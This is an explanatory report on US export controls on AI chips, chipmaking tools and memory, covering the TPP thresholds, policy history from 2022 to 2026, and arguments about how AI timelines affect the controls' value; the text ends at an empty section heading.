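# AI chip export controls under short and long AI timelines

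## What the controls restrict and why computing power matters

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips and of the machines needed to make them. In December 2024 it added the fast memory that sits beside such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes these export controls and decides on licence applications. Foreign companies have to obey the controls too, because under the "foreign direct product rule" the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software or tools, which include nearly every advanced chip in the world.

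The official purpose of the controls is national security. BIS argued in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that computing power lets a foreign government train and run models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Much of the dispute over the controls concerns timing.

### What an AI chip does

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding a third, an enormous number of times. A laptop's processor does a modest number of these operations at once, while an AI chip gives up flexibility to do many thousands. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts still use as a point of comparison, can perform nearly a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

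Developers use such chips for training and inference. Training produces the model's weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it, and the cycle repeats over trillions of words. Thousands of chips work on the same run for weeks and constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. During inference, the finished model's weights stay fixed while the chips calculate a response to what the user typed.

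The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models that took more than 10^25 operations to train (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). One H100 running at peak speed would need about 320 years to perform that many operations, while ten thousand running at a third of peak would need about five weeks.

AI developers have kept buying more computing power, or compute, because it has kept improving their models. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and compute grow together. That let companies forecast how much a larger training run would improve a model before paying for it. Ansari estimates that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Better algorithms also improve models by getting more out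 of the same chips, and Ansari counts such gains among the main threats to any policy that works through hardware.

Inference compute determines how many copies of a model can run at once and how long each can work. A company with twice the chips can serve about twice as many users, or put twice as many AI programmers on a problem. Since 2024, developers have also improved answers by having models reason at length before replying, so some of a model's ability now depends on how much compute is available when it is used.

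Ansari gives three reasons to control chips rather than data or algorithms. Training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can deny people chips, whereas an algorithm spreads as soon as someone publishes it. Regulators can also count operations, which gives them a rough proxy for capability.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia leads the first stage of making AI chips, which is design, followed by AMD and Broadcom. Google designs chips for its own use. Nvidia's lead depends on software as much as on hardware. Programmers have spent years writing for CUDA, its programming platform, and customers who leave Nvidia have to solve again many problems that CUDA already solves. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis of the October 2022 rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think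 tank, cited an estimate that Nvidia then had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Chip designers depend on electronic design automation, the software for laying out billions of transistors, which comes almost entirely from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA.

Few chip designers own a factory. Most send their finished layouts to a foundry, which for leading AI chips is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). TSMC makes Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors, on a process it tailored for Nvidia, according to the reseller PNY's datasheet, *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories. China's most advanced foundry is the Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

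The critical step in chipmaking is lithography, which prints the circuit pattern onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use a longer wavelength and blur fine detail. Factories can work around this with multi-patterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. The extra passes take time and create more chances for error. TSMC made its early 7-nanometre chips this way, and SMIC did the same for the processor in a 2023 Huawei phone, as CSIS describes in *Where the Chips Fall*. (Nanometre figures are names of generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.) Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers between exposures. Their main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo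 Electron in Japan.

AI chips also need fast memory, because AI work moves a great deal of data and a processor sits idle while it waits. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks memory chips on top of one another and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. According to CSIS, SK Hynix had 53 percent of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. CSIS also says HBM is 130 times as fast as ordinary memory, but this overstates the gain because it compares all the stacks on an H100 with a single ordinary module.

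Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on one base so closely that they behave almost as a single chip. TSMC dominates this step too, and specialists such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States do similar work. Server makers mount the packages in groups of four or eight, and data-centre operators link the servers into clusters. The largest operators are American, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. The big buyers in China are Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them draw up to seven megawatts, excluding cooling.

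### Chips, tools and memory

The best-known controls require exporters to get a licence before sending China any finished chip above a performance threshold. BIS also regulates foundries, because a Chinese company could otherwise design its own chip and have TSMC make it. A foundry must presume that any advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip unless, for example, an approved designer vouches for its performance or the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. In November 2026 BIS narrowed these exceptions for designers in countries subject to the licence requirement.

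The same November rule extends chip controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to firms with Chinese headquarters or parent companies. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that the limit applies to "linked data centers" as a whole, so an operator cannot avoid it by spreading a customer over several connected sites.

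Controls on chipmaking tools are meant to limit China's ability to make its own chips. According to CSIS, the 2022 controls required licences for equipment that makes processors at roughly the 16-nanometre generation or better, working memory at 18 nanometres or better, and storage chips of 128 layers or more. They also covered components that Chinese toolmakers might buy to build their own machines. American engineers service many of the restricted machines on site, so a factory that loses their help may struggle to keep its existing equipment running. BIS revised the list in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), and the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies could have replaced American suppliers, adopted their own restrictions.

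In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of HBM sold separately from processors. Without HBM, even a good Chinese-designed processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The controls apply to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. The chip threshold applies instead to HBM already packaged with a processor.

### The performance threshold, worked through

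BIS measures a chip by its "total processing performance", or TPP. The definition stands in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers in the calculation. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

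The top restricted class covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could use in large numbers to match a big one. A second, lower class, mainly for data-centre chips, covers those with a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The 1,600 threshold applies only together with a density test, so CSIS is imprecise in describing the 2023 change as a cut in the threshold from 4,800 to 1,600.

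Datasheets contain a trap. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, with a footnote that the figure assumes "sparsity", a trick that skips multiplications by zero and doubles the nominal speed. BIS counts only the speed without it. So the right input is 989.5, and

989.5 × 16 = 15,832

which is 3.3 times the threshold. The 8-bit figures give the same answer: half of 3,958 is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

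Nvidia lists the same processing speeds for the H200 as for the H100, which it succeeded, and Nvidia (2023) attaches the same sparsity note, so the H200's TPP is also 15,832. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) supports this figure. In it, BIS opened case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and named the H200 as an example. If the datasheet figure were not halved, the H200's TPP would come out at 31,664, above the limit.

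Nvidia built the H20 for China after the 2023 rules. Press and analysts' reports usually put it at 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which gives a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. The H20 therefore meets neither test for the lower class, which is unlikely to be an accident.

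| Chip | Speed at 16 bits, no sparsity (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 3.35 | Above 4,800; eligible for case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| H200 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 4.8 | Same as the H100 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | about 4.0 | Below the published thresholds; BIS required a licence by letter from April 2025 |

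TPP does not capture the differences shown in the memory column. To produce each word or fragment of a word, a chip has to read essentially all of the model's weights. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times a second, an H20 about 57 times and an H200 about 69. For a single user, the H20 could therefore be faster than the H100, even though it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each read of the weights then serves all of them and arithmetic speed becomes the limit again. The H100 is much faster for training. TPP is a decent measure of a chip's value for training but a poor one for some kinds of inference, which helps explain why BIS added a memory limit in 2026.

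The same unit sets the limit on rented compute. BIS drew that line at an aggregate TPP of 12,000,000, equal to about 758 H100s.

### The timing question

The controls affect China in two ways. They immediately leave Chinese companies with less computing power, higher prices or weaker chips. Over several years, they also help Chinese chipmakers, which gain revenue and experience from customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and they give Beijing a strong reason to subsidise those chipmakers. CSIS set out this objection to the controls in 2022 and called its reasoning sound, but answered that the controls on chipmaking tools exist to block the Chinese substitutes too. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the December 2024 rules aimed both to delay China's advanced AI and to impair its domestic chip industry. If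 the tool controls only partly block those substitutes, the value of the controls depends on which effect is larger when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do most valuable cognitive work and changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution.

People with short timelines expect transformative AI within a few years, while people with long timelines expect it after a decade or more. The crossover date is the year after which the controls would leave the United States worse off than if it had never imposed them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls halve China's computing power until 2031, but that by 2035 its chip industry is larger than it would have been without them, and American firms have lost the Chinese market for good. The crossover then falls in the early 2030s. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2028 should favour the controls, and someone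 who expects it in 2045 has reason to oppose them, even if they agree on every fact about chips. There may also be no crossover date. If China would have subsidised its chipmakers just as heavily anyway, or if the lack of foreign tools slows them by more than the extra customers help, the controls reduce China's computing power in every year and never leave the United States worse off.

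## How beliefs about AI's arrival shaped US chip policy, 2022 to 2026

On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced a new aim for American chip policy in a speech at a Washington think tank. Earlier officials had tried to keep China one or two generations behind, but Sullivan said, "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." On 7 October BIS released the first chip and tool controls, with a presumption that it would refuse licences.

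A two-generation lead over China is comfortable if chips are one military input among many. But if computing power decides who first builds an AI system that can transform an economy or an army, the lead is less comfortable because every chip China gets before then counts. Some of the officials who planned the rules held the second view, while others had older worries, such as missiles. The public evidence of what each official believed comes mostly from interviews they gave in 2025 and 2026.

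### From denying machines to denying chips

The first Trump administration restricted Chinese chip firms without any particular view of AI. In 2019 it put the telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to receive American goods. Gregory Allen of CSIS told The Wire China that the listing hurt Huawei much less than officials had promised, because suppliers argued that goods shipped from outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which let it stop TSMC from making Huawei's chips. It also blacklisted the Chinese chipmaker SMIC and pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's best machines from China.

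Meanwhile a few researchers were working out a policy aimed at AI, several of them at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Jason Matheny had founded it in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the dangers of advanced AI, among other causes. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, a 2025 article drawing on interviews with more than ten former officials and experts, traces the policy to the researchers' 2020 papers. Tarun Chhabra proposed that the United States and its allies agree on the terms for exporting leading AI chips to China. Saif Khan argued for controls on chipmaking tools to keep China reliant on democracies for its best chips. Ben Buchanan identified computing power as a key input to AI and warned that Washington was running out of time to restrain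 China's access to it. Chris McGuire led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel created by Congress, which recommended controls on chipmaking tools in 2021. All five joined the Biden administration.

Their first plan was to stop Chinese factories from buying advanced chipmaking tools. Without those tools, China would have no equivalent of Nvidia, and Chinese AI developers would keep buying American chips. This plan avoids much of the harm that critics now attribute to the controls, since a company that can buy an H100 has little reason to wait for a domestic substitute.

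By 2021 some officials had decided that keeping China dependent on foreign chips was not enough. Nobody knew what a developer might do with a very large number of the best chips, and China could buy them. So these officials sought support for a ban on chips as well as chipmaking tools. Most of the dispute over AI timelines concerns the chip ban. A ban on tools holds back Chinese chipmakers whenever advanced AI arrives, but a ban on chips also pushes Chinese buyers toward those chipmakers. Someone who expected little from AI before the 2040s would have had a much weaker reason to add the chip ban, but still some reason, because advanced chips also run weapons simulations.

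### What the officials expected

McGuire gave the most specific account on *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, a 2026 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank he joined after leaving the White House. He said the group's theory in 2021 and 2022 was that the "scaling laws", the smooth curves OpenAI had reported in 2020, would hold. If they did, AI would become very capable quite suddenly, and computing power would matter more each year. His examples of the consequences were mostly military: logistics, battlefield decisions, autonomous weapons and, above all, an advantage in cyberattack and defence.

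Some of his colleagues were entirely convinced, while McGuire tentatively placed himself among those who thought it a strong possibility but not guaranteed. He said they agreed on the policy anyway because they judged its return to be "very positive, no matter what".

That last judgement implies that the controls have no crossover date, or none worth worrying about. It is true only if the controls pay off even in a world where AI improves slowly and China has twenty years to build its own industry. In explaining it, McGuire instead described a world where AI chips matter a great deal, and said the policy is obviously good there. Few of the policy's critics would disagree with him about that world.

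The former officials who spoke to WIRED gave several motives. Some said they were explicitly thinking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which WIRED defines as AI superior to humans in all intellectual fields. Others worried about particular AI abilities, such as automated hacking, propaganda and the design of biological weapons, or about abilities nobody had foreseen. Still others cited reports, not directly involving AI, that a Chinese company may have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. Some also believed that a powerful AI system might help build a better one, so a small lead would compound.

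WIRED did not name the people who had AGI in mind. The named officials mostly cite military uses. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS from the spring of 2022 after more than thirty years at the Pentagon, said he knew AI was the future of warfare. He added that planners would prefer a Chinese opponent with worse technology whether or not AI was near an inflection point. Chhabra, by then head of national security policy at the AI developer Anthropic, said American technology should not help adversaries build AI for use against American troops. Sullivan told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages. None of them gave a year by which they had expected transformative AI.

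The record supports the claim that people who took rapid AI progress seriously designed the policy, and that at least some of them thought AGI might be close. It does not show that a forecast persuaded the president or the cabinet. People may also remember their early views as clearer than they were, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the rules, and it then became flattering to have believed in scaling early. But the 2020 papers show that the interest in computing power was real at the time.

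### Why the rules came out in October 2022

Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. He told his staff to keep them narrow, using phrases like "use a scalpel", although he told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general.

Nvidia's production schedule then helped determine the timing of the controls. The company was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese buyers could get it and while China's own chipmaking was still weak. On 2 August, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with missile launches and large military exercises around the island. A former official told The Wire China that the exercises made steps already under way more urgent, but that the controls were not a direct response to them. Later that month, the administration privately told Nvidia it would need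 licences to sell the H100 and its predecessor, the A100, to China.

The officials knew the main objections to the controls. According to WIRED, experts believed that China might eventually build an independent chip industry anyway, and the cut-off might lead companies elsewhere to design supply chains without American parts. White House staff also studied how Beijing might retaliate, for instance against Apple or by withholding critical minerals. Estevez recalls that the White House wanted to restrict more items, while the Commerce Department, which is responsible for economic growth, wanted a more tailored list.

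The Netherlands and Japan had not yet agreed to restrict their own toolmakers, so the United States went first and accepted that its companies would lose sales. Both governments agreed in January 2023. Estevez said the US pitch to them was "Artificial intelligence is the future", and that it persuaded them. Kazuto Suzuki of the University of Tokyo told The Wire China that Japan did want to keep China from developing AI for military use, but that it was also following the United States and preferred losing Chinese business to a conflict with Washington.

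### Tighter rules and Raimondo's "speed bumps"

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rules with the A800 and H800, modified versions of its two best chips that Chinese customers could legally buy. In October 2023 BIS banned those too and extended the licence requirement to the overseas facilities of companies headquartered in China. Officials had argued for months over where to set the new limit. One person told The Wire China that the Commerce Department, under Secretary Gina Raimondo, proposed to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and that the other three agencies and the White House rejected this. BIS still gave a military reason for the rules, describing them as limits on China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage".

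Congress mostly wanted stricter controls. In 2023 Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review in which he accused BIS of too often putting individual companies' commercial interests before national security. In October 2024 the press reported that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei, and BIS responded by scrutinising foundries more closely. The December 2024 rules covered high-bandwidth memory and extended American authority to chipmaking tools made anywhere, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands. According to Squire Patton Boggs, they took effect on 2 December, with compliance with some provisions due by 31 December. The rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI, which is closer to what the 2022 planners say they had in mind than the language about military modernisation and human rights that accompanied the first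 rules.

That same month Raimondo told the *Wall Street Journal* that "trying to hold China back is a fool's errand" and called export controls "speed bumps". She had nonetheless favoured extending the controls to Chinese companies' facilities abroad, and one person familiar with the talks with the allies remembered her as willing to threaten the allies. Controls that work as speed bumps delay China by a few years, and the value of that delay depends on when transformative AI arrives. To someone who expects it in the 2040s, a few years in the 2020s are worth little, and Raimondo's remark sounds like an admission of failure. Someone who expects it by 2030 can agree with her and still want more controls.

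Former officials also think the delay grows with time. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model at the start of 2025, many people took it as proof that the controls had failed, but McGuire said he was not surprised. A company could still build a fairly good model with relatively few chips, but each new generation needs more, so a developer short of chips should find it steadily harder to stay only six months behind. On this view, nobody could have judged the 2022 rules by the models of 2025. The argument is reasonable, but it postpones any test of the controls and depends on compute requirements continuing to grow.

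The Biden administration's last major step was the "AI diffusion" rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025. Officials feared that China was getting chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The rule would have created a worldwide tiered licensing system for AI chips and controls on the weights of certain AI models. Nvidia called it a "regulatory morass", and American allies also objected. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but it did not issue a replacement for eighteen months.

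### The second Trump administration sells the H20 and the H200

President Trump began by tightening chip controls. In April 2025 his administration required licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just below the published thresholds. Several Biden officials told WIRED that they would have done the same with more time, and McGuire calls their failure to do so an oversight.

In July the administration reversed the decision after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, reportedly lobbied the president. In August Trump said he would license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and AMD got the same terms for its MI308 chip. At a press conference on 11 August he called the H20 "obsolete" but said it still had a market. Buchanan called the deal a "unilateral surrender". Liza Tobin, who had handled China policy at the National Security Council under both presidents,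 made what is essentially the short-timelines case against the sale, arguing that it helped China get from its current chip shortage to the self-reliance it wanted later.

Trump's reasons had little to do with how soon powerful AI might arrive. Officials who spoke to The Wire China doubted that there was a strategy. They said export controls had become something to trade in talks with Beijing, and the National Security Council had lost the specialists who had worked on them. One former official compared the situation to building a nonproliferation regime "with no physicists". But the administration also tightened some controls. On 29 August 2025 it announced that Intel, Samsung and SK Hynix would need individual licences to ship equipment to their own Chinese subsidiaries, and it imposed a similar restriction on TSMC.

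In December 2025, after meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has between six and seven times the H20's performance on the measure that BIS uses. The formal rule followed on 15 January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions:

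- Shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- The sales may not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers.
- Chinese customers must follow compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security.

A 25 percent tariff also applies to H200 chips bound for China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the tariff applies when they enter the United States for testing on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so a tariff on imports probably has a stronger legal basis than the cut of H20 revenue did.

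Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS under Trump, said that controls should evolve with technology and that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Huang had argued for months that shutting American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. Both arguments concern long-run leadership of the chip market and are strongest if the contest lasts for decades, but neither man is on record in these exchanges as saying that it will. The administration adopted a policy that suits long timelines, though it has not publicly stated a view on timelines.

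McGuire, who helped build the policy that Trump was dismantling, called the result "incoherent". He pointed out that American AI companies were short of chips, which made selling any to China hard to justify, and that the administration had stopped updating the controls on chipmaking tools.

Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026). He seems to have wanted more, since three people told The Information that he had pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Washington cleared ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back most of the imports because it wanted its companies to use domestic chips.

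### Rented computing power and the November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could rent AI chips abroad while Washington debated export controls. The 2023 rules required a licence for advanced chips exported to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but BIS did not say whether this covered a data centre in Malaysia that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. McGuire said on the podcast that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on an American company's cloud.

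The case for letting Chinese companies rent AI chips through the cloud also rested on a belief about timing. If AI suddenly became dangerous, Washington could order cloud companies to cut off their Chinese customers immediately. A halt to chip exports would take years to have much effect, because China would keep the chips it already had. McGuire thought this argument had once been fair, but that AI had become too capable for it to hold. The cutoff might also fail, since a Chinese developer can rent through a front company.

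On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that Chinese-headquartered companies need licences for advanced chips anywhere in the world (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*). The May 2025 decision on the diffusion rule had put this in doubt, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. In July, however, BIS eased its controls on the United Arab Emirates, one of the countries that had worried the officials who wrote the diffusion rule.

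In October the *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had developed a close relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive of Nvidia's customer Megaspeed, and that US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. Beijing denies this. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets had suffered, according to The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO*. On 5 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for Jensen Huang to attend a closed briefing, and he resigned on 12 November. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive. Intelligence officials had reportedly briefed Trump well before the story broke, and he said he did not wish he had acted sooner.

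BIS announced its rule on remote access three days after the resignation. The text is 132 pages long, so the scandal cannot have produced it, though it may have affected the timing. Reports give different dates for the rule because the press release went out on Sunday 15 November and the text went on public display the next day. BIS confirms in *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* that the rule took effect on 19 November, when the Federal Register published it.

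Besides the limit on computing power for Chinese firms, the rule contains these terms:

- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips will end up in the wrong hands. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
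- BIS will judge applications to supply Chinese customers case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.
- The diffusion rule, which BIS never enforced, formally disappears.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

The stated motive is to deny companies from "countries of concern" the use of American chips to train advanced models, because such models could support military and intelligence work. The text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence" because, according to a footnote, an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, replaced one term with the other. The change is evidence of the White House's preferred term, but very weak evidence of when anyone there expects the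 technology to surpass people.

Who wrote the rule may be more informative. BIS (2026) described it in a press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an odd way for an agency to describe its own regulation. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies had disagreed over whether to issue the rule. That fits with the reports that the head of BIS had been speeding up H200 sales.

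The rule is also open to legal challenge. BIS maintains that the 2023 rules already prohibited renting compute to Chinese companies in this way, but it had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its regulations. It had also urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand its authority over such services and would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power. On 18 November, near the end of the outgoing Congress, WilmerHale still described the bill as a proposal. Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

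The rule came out in the week that Trump was due to meet Xi in Asia. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. On 17 November Kress told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and that its sales forecast included none. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she gave no reason. Either Beijing's limits on imports or the anger in both parties in Congress would be enough to explain the halt. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee on national security and export controls. The licensing policy of January 2026 still stands, so the company's next chief executive could ask to resume H200 sales without a change in the rules.

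## The case that controls pay off because transformative AI is near

The fullest public case for the controls on grounds of timing is Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025 that he has since extended in four others. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic. His company competes with Chinese AI developers, so he has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a stated fear of what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. The argument runs roughly as follows:

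1. What an AI system can do, and how many copies of it can work at once, depends on compute.
2. China cannot make enough good AI chips for itself and will not be able to for several years.
3. AI that outperforms almost everyone at almost all cognitive work will probably arrive within those years.
4. A country that has such AI first, and in quantity, may be able to turn a short lead into a lasting one.
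5. Delaying China by one to three years is therefore worth the lost sales and the Chinese retaliation.

### Cheaper models and more chips

In a hypothetical example from Amodei, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. If a new method gets twice as much out of each chip, the 40 percent model costs $5 million. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year.

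Amodei argues that as this happens, companies spend the same or more on chips and get a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. He expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would have those chips. If China had them too, it could put more of its talent and capital into military uses than the United States would, and it has a larger industrial base to build on. If China did not have them, only the United States and its allies would have the technology, at least for a while. By June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected powerful AI after one or two more years of scaling, about a year later than his earlier estimate.

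China's own factories are far from supplying millions of comparable chips. City Journal's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* cites a 2025 Commerce Department estimate that SMIC could make only 200,000 of Huawei's best AI chip, the Ascend 910C. TSMC planned to make more than 10 million Nvidia chips in 2026. Even if SMIC doubled its output, it would make one chip for every 25 of Nvidia's, and its chips would be weaker. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a 2026 podcast transcript from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, puts American production of AI compute at about 50 times China's.

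### The critical period

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the "critical period" for building powerful AI very probably falls within those years. A delay matters most if it covers that period, even if China catches up in chipmaking afterwards. Amodei concedes that China will eventually build its own chips, so he does not think the controls can delay it by more than a few years.

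He argues that a few years could still be decisive because each generation of AI can help design the next, so the leader may pull further ahead. He also expects a large military effect, and in the June essay he compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. In Senate testimony, his colleague Chhabra (2025) repeated Sullivan's call for as large a lead as possible, arguing that AI could transform science, technology and manufacturing "in just years, not decades".

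Anthropic claims that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. As a rough check, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that leading American labs have about 16 times the compute of Chinese labs and that, on past trends, this should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the lead.

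80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If China somehow lost all of them, the compute gap would triple to about 48-fold and the lead would grow by five months, to 18. This calculation mixes figures for a few labs with a figure for the whole country, and it extrapolates the trend to ratios nobody has observed. Still, it supports the lower half of Anthropic's range, provided that copying stops. A 24-month lead would require a gap of about 170-fold, and the three years in Amodei's comparison would require more than 2,000-fold, unless AI that does AI research lengthens the lead by itself.

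In January 2026 Amodei wrote that denying China chips and chipmaking tools would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He believed that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he thought democracies could slow down only by as much as they lead, or Chinese projects that had not slowed would overtake them. He therefore asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking tools to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

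The two uses of the lead are in some tension. If American labs spend a year of it on caution, they no longer have that year as an advantage when powerful AI arrives. People who support the controls to secure a lasting American advantage should want to use as little of the lead as possible on caution, while those who support them for safety should want to use most of it that way.

Amodei's support for the chip ban does not depend entirely on his expecting powerful AI soon. In a footnote to the January 2026 essay, he says he would oppose sales to China even if powerful AI were much further off. He thinks China is determined to build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, so selling it chips gives it a boost without making it dependent. If he is right, the ban has no crossover date, and the delay it causes is valuable even on long timelines, though more so on short ones.

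### Copying a model and running it

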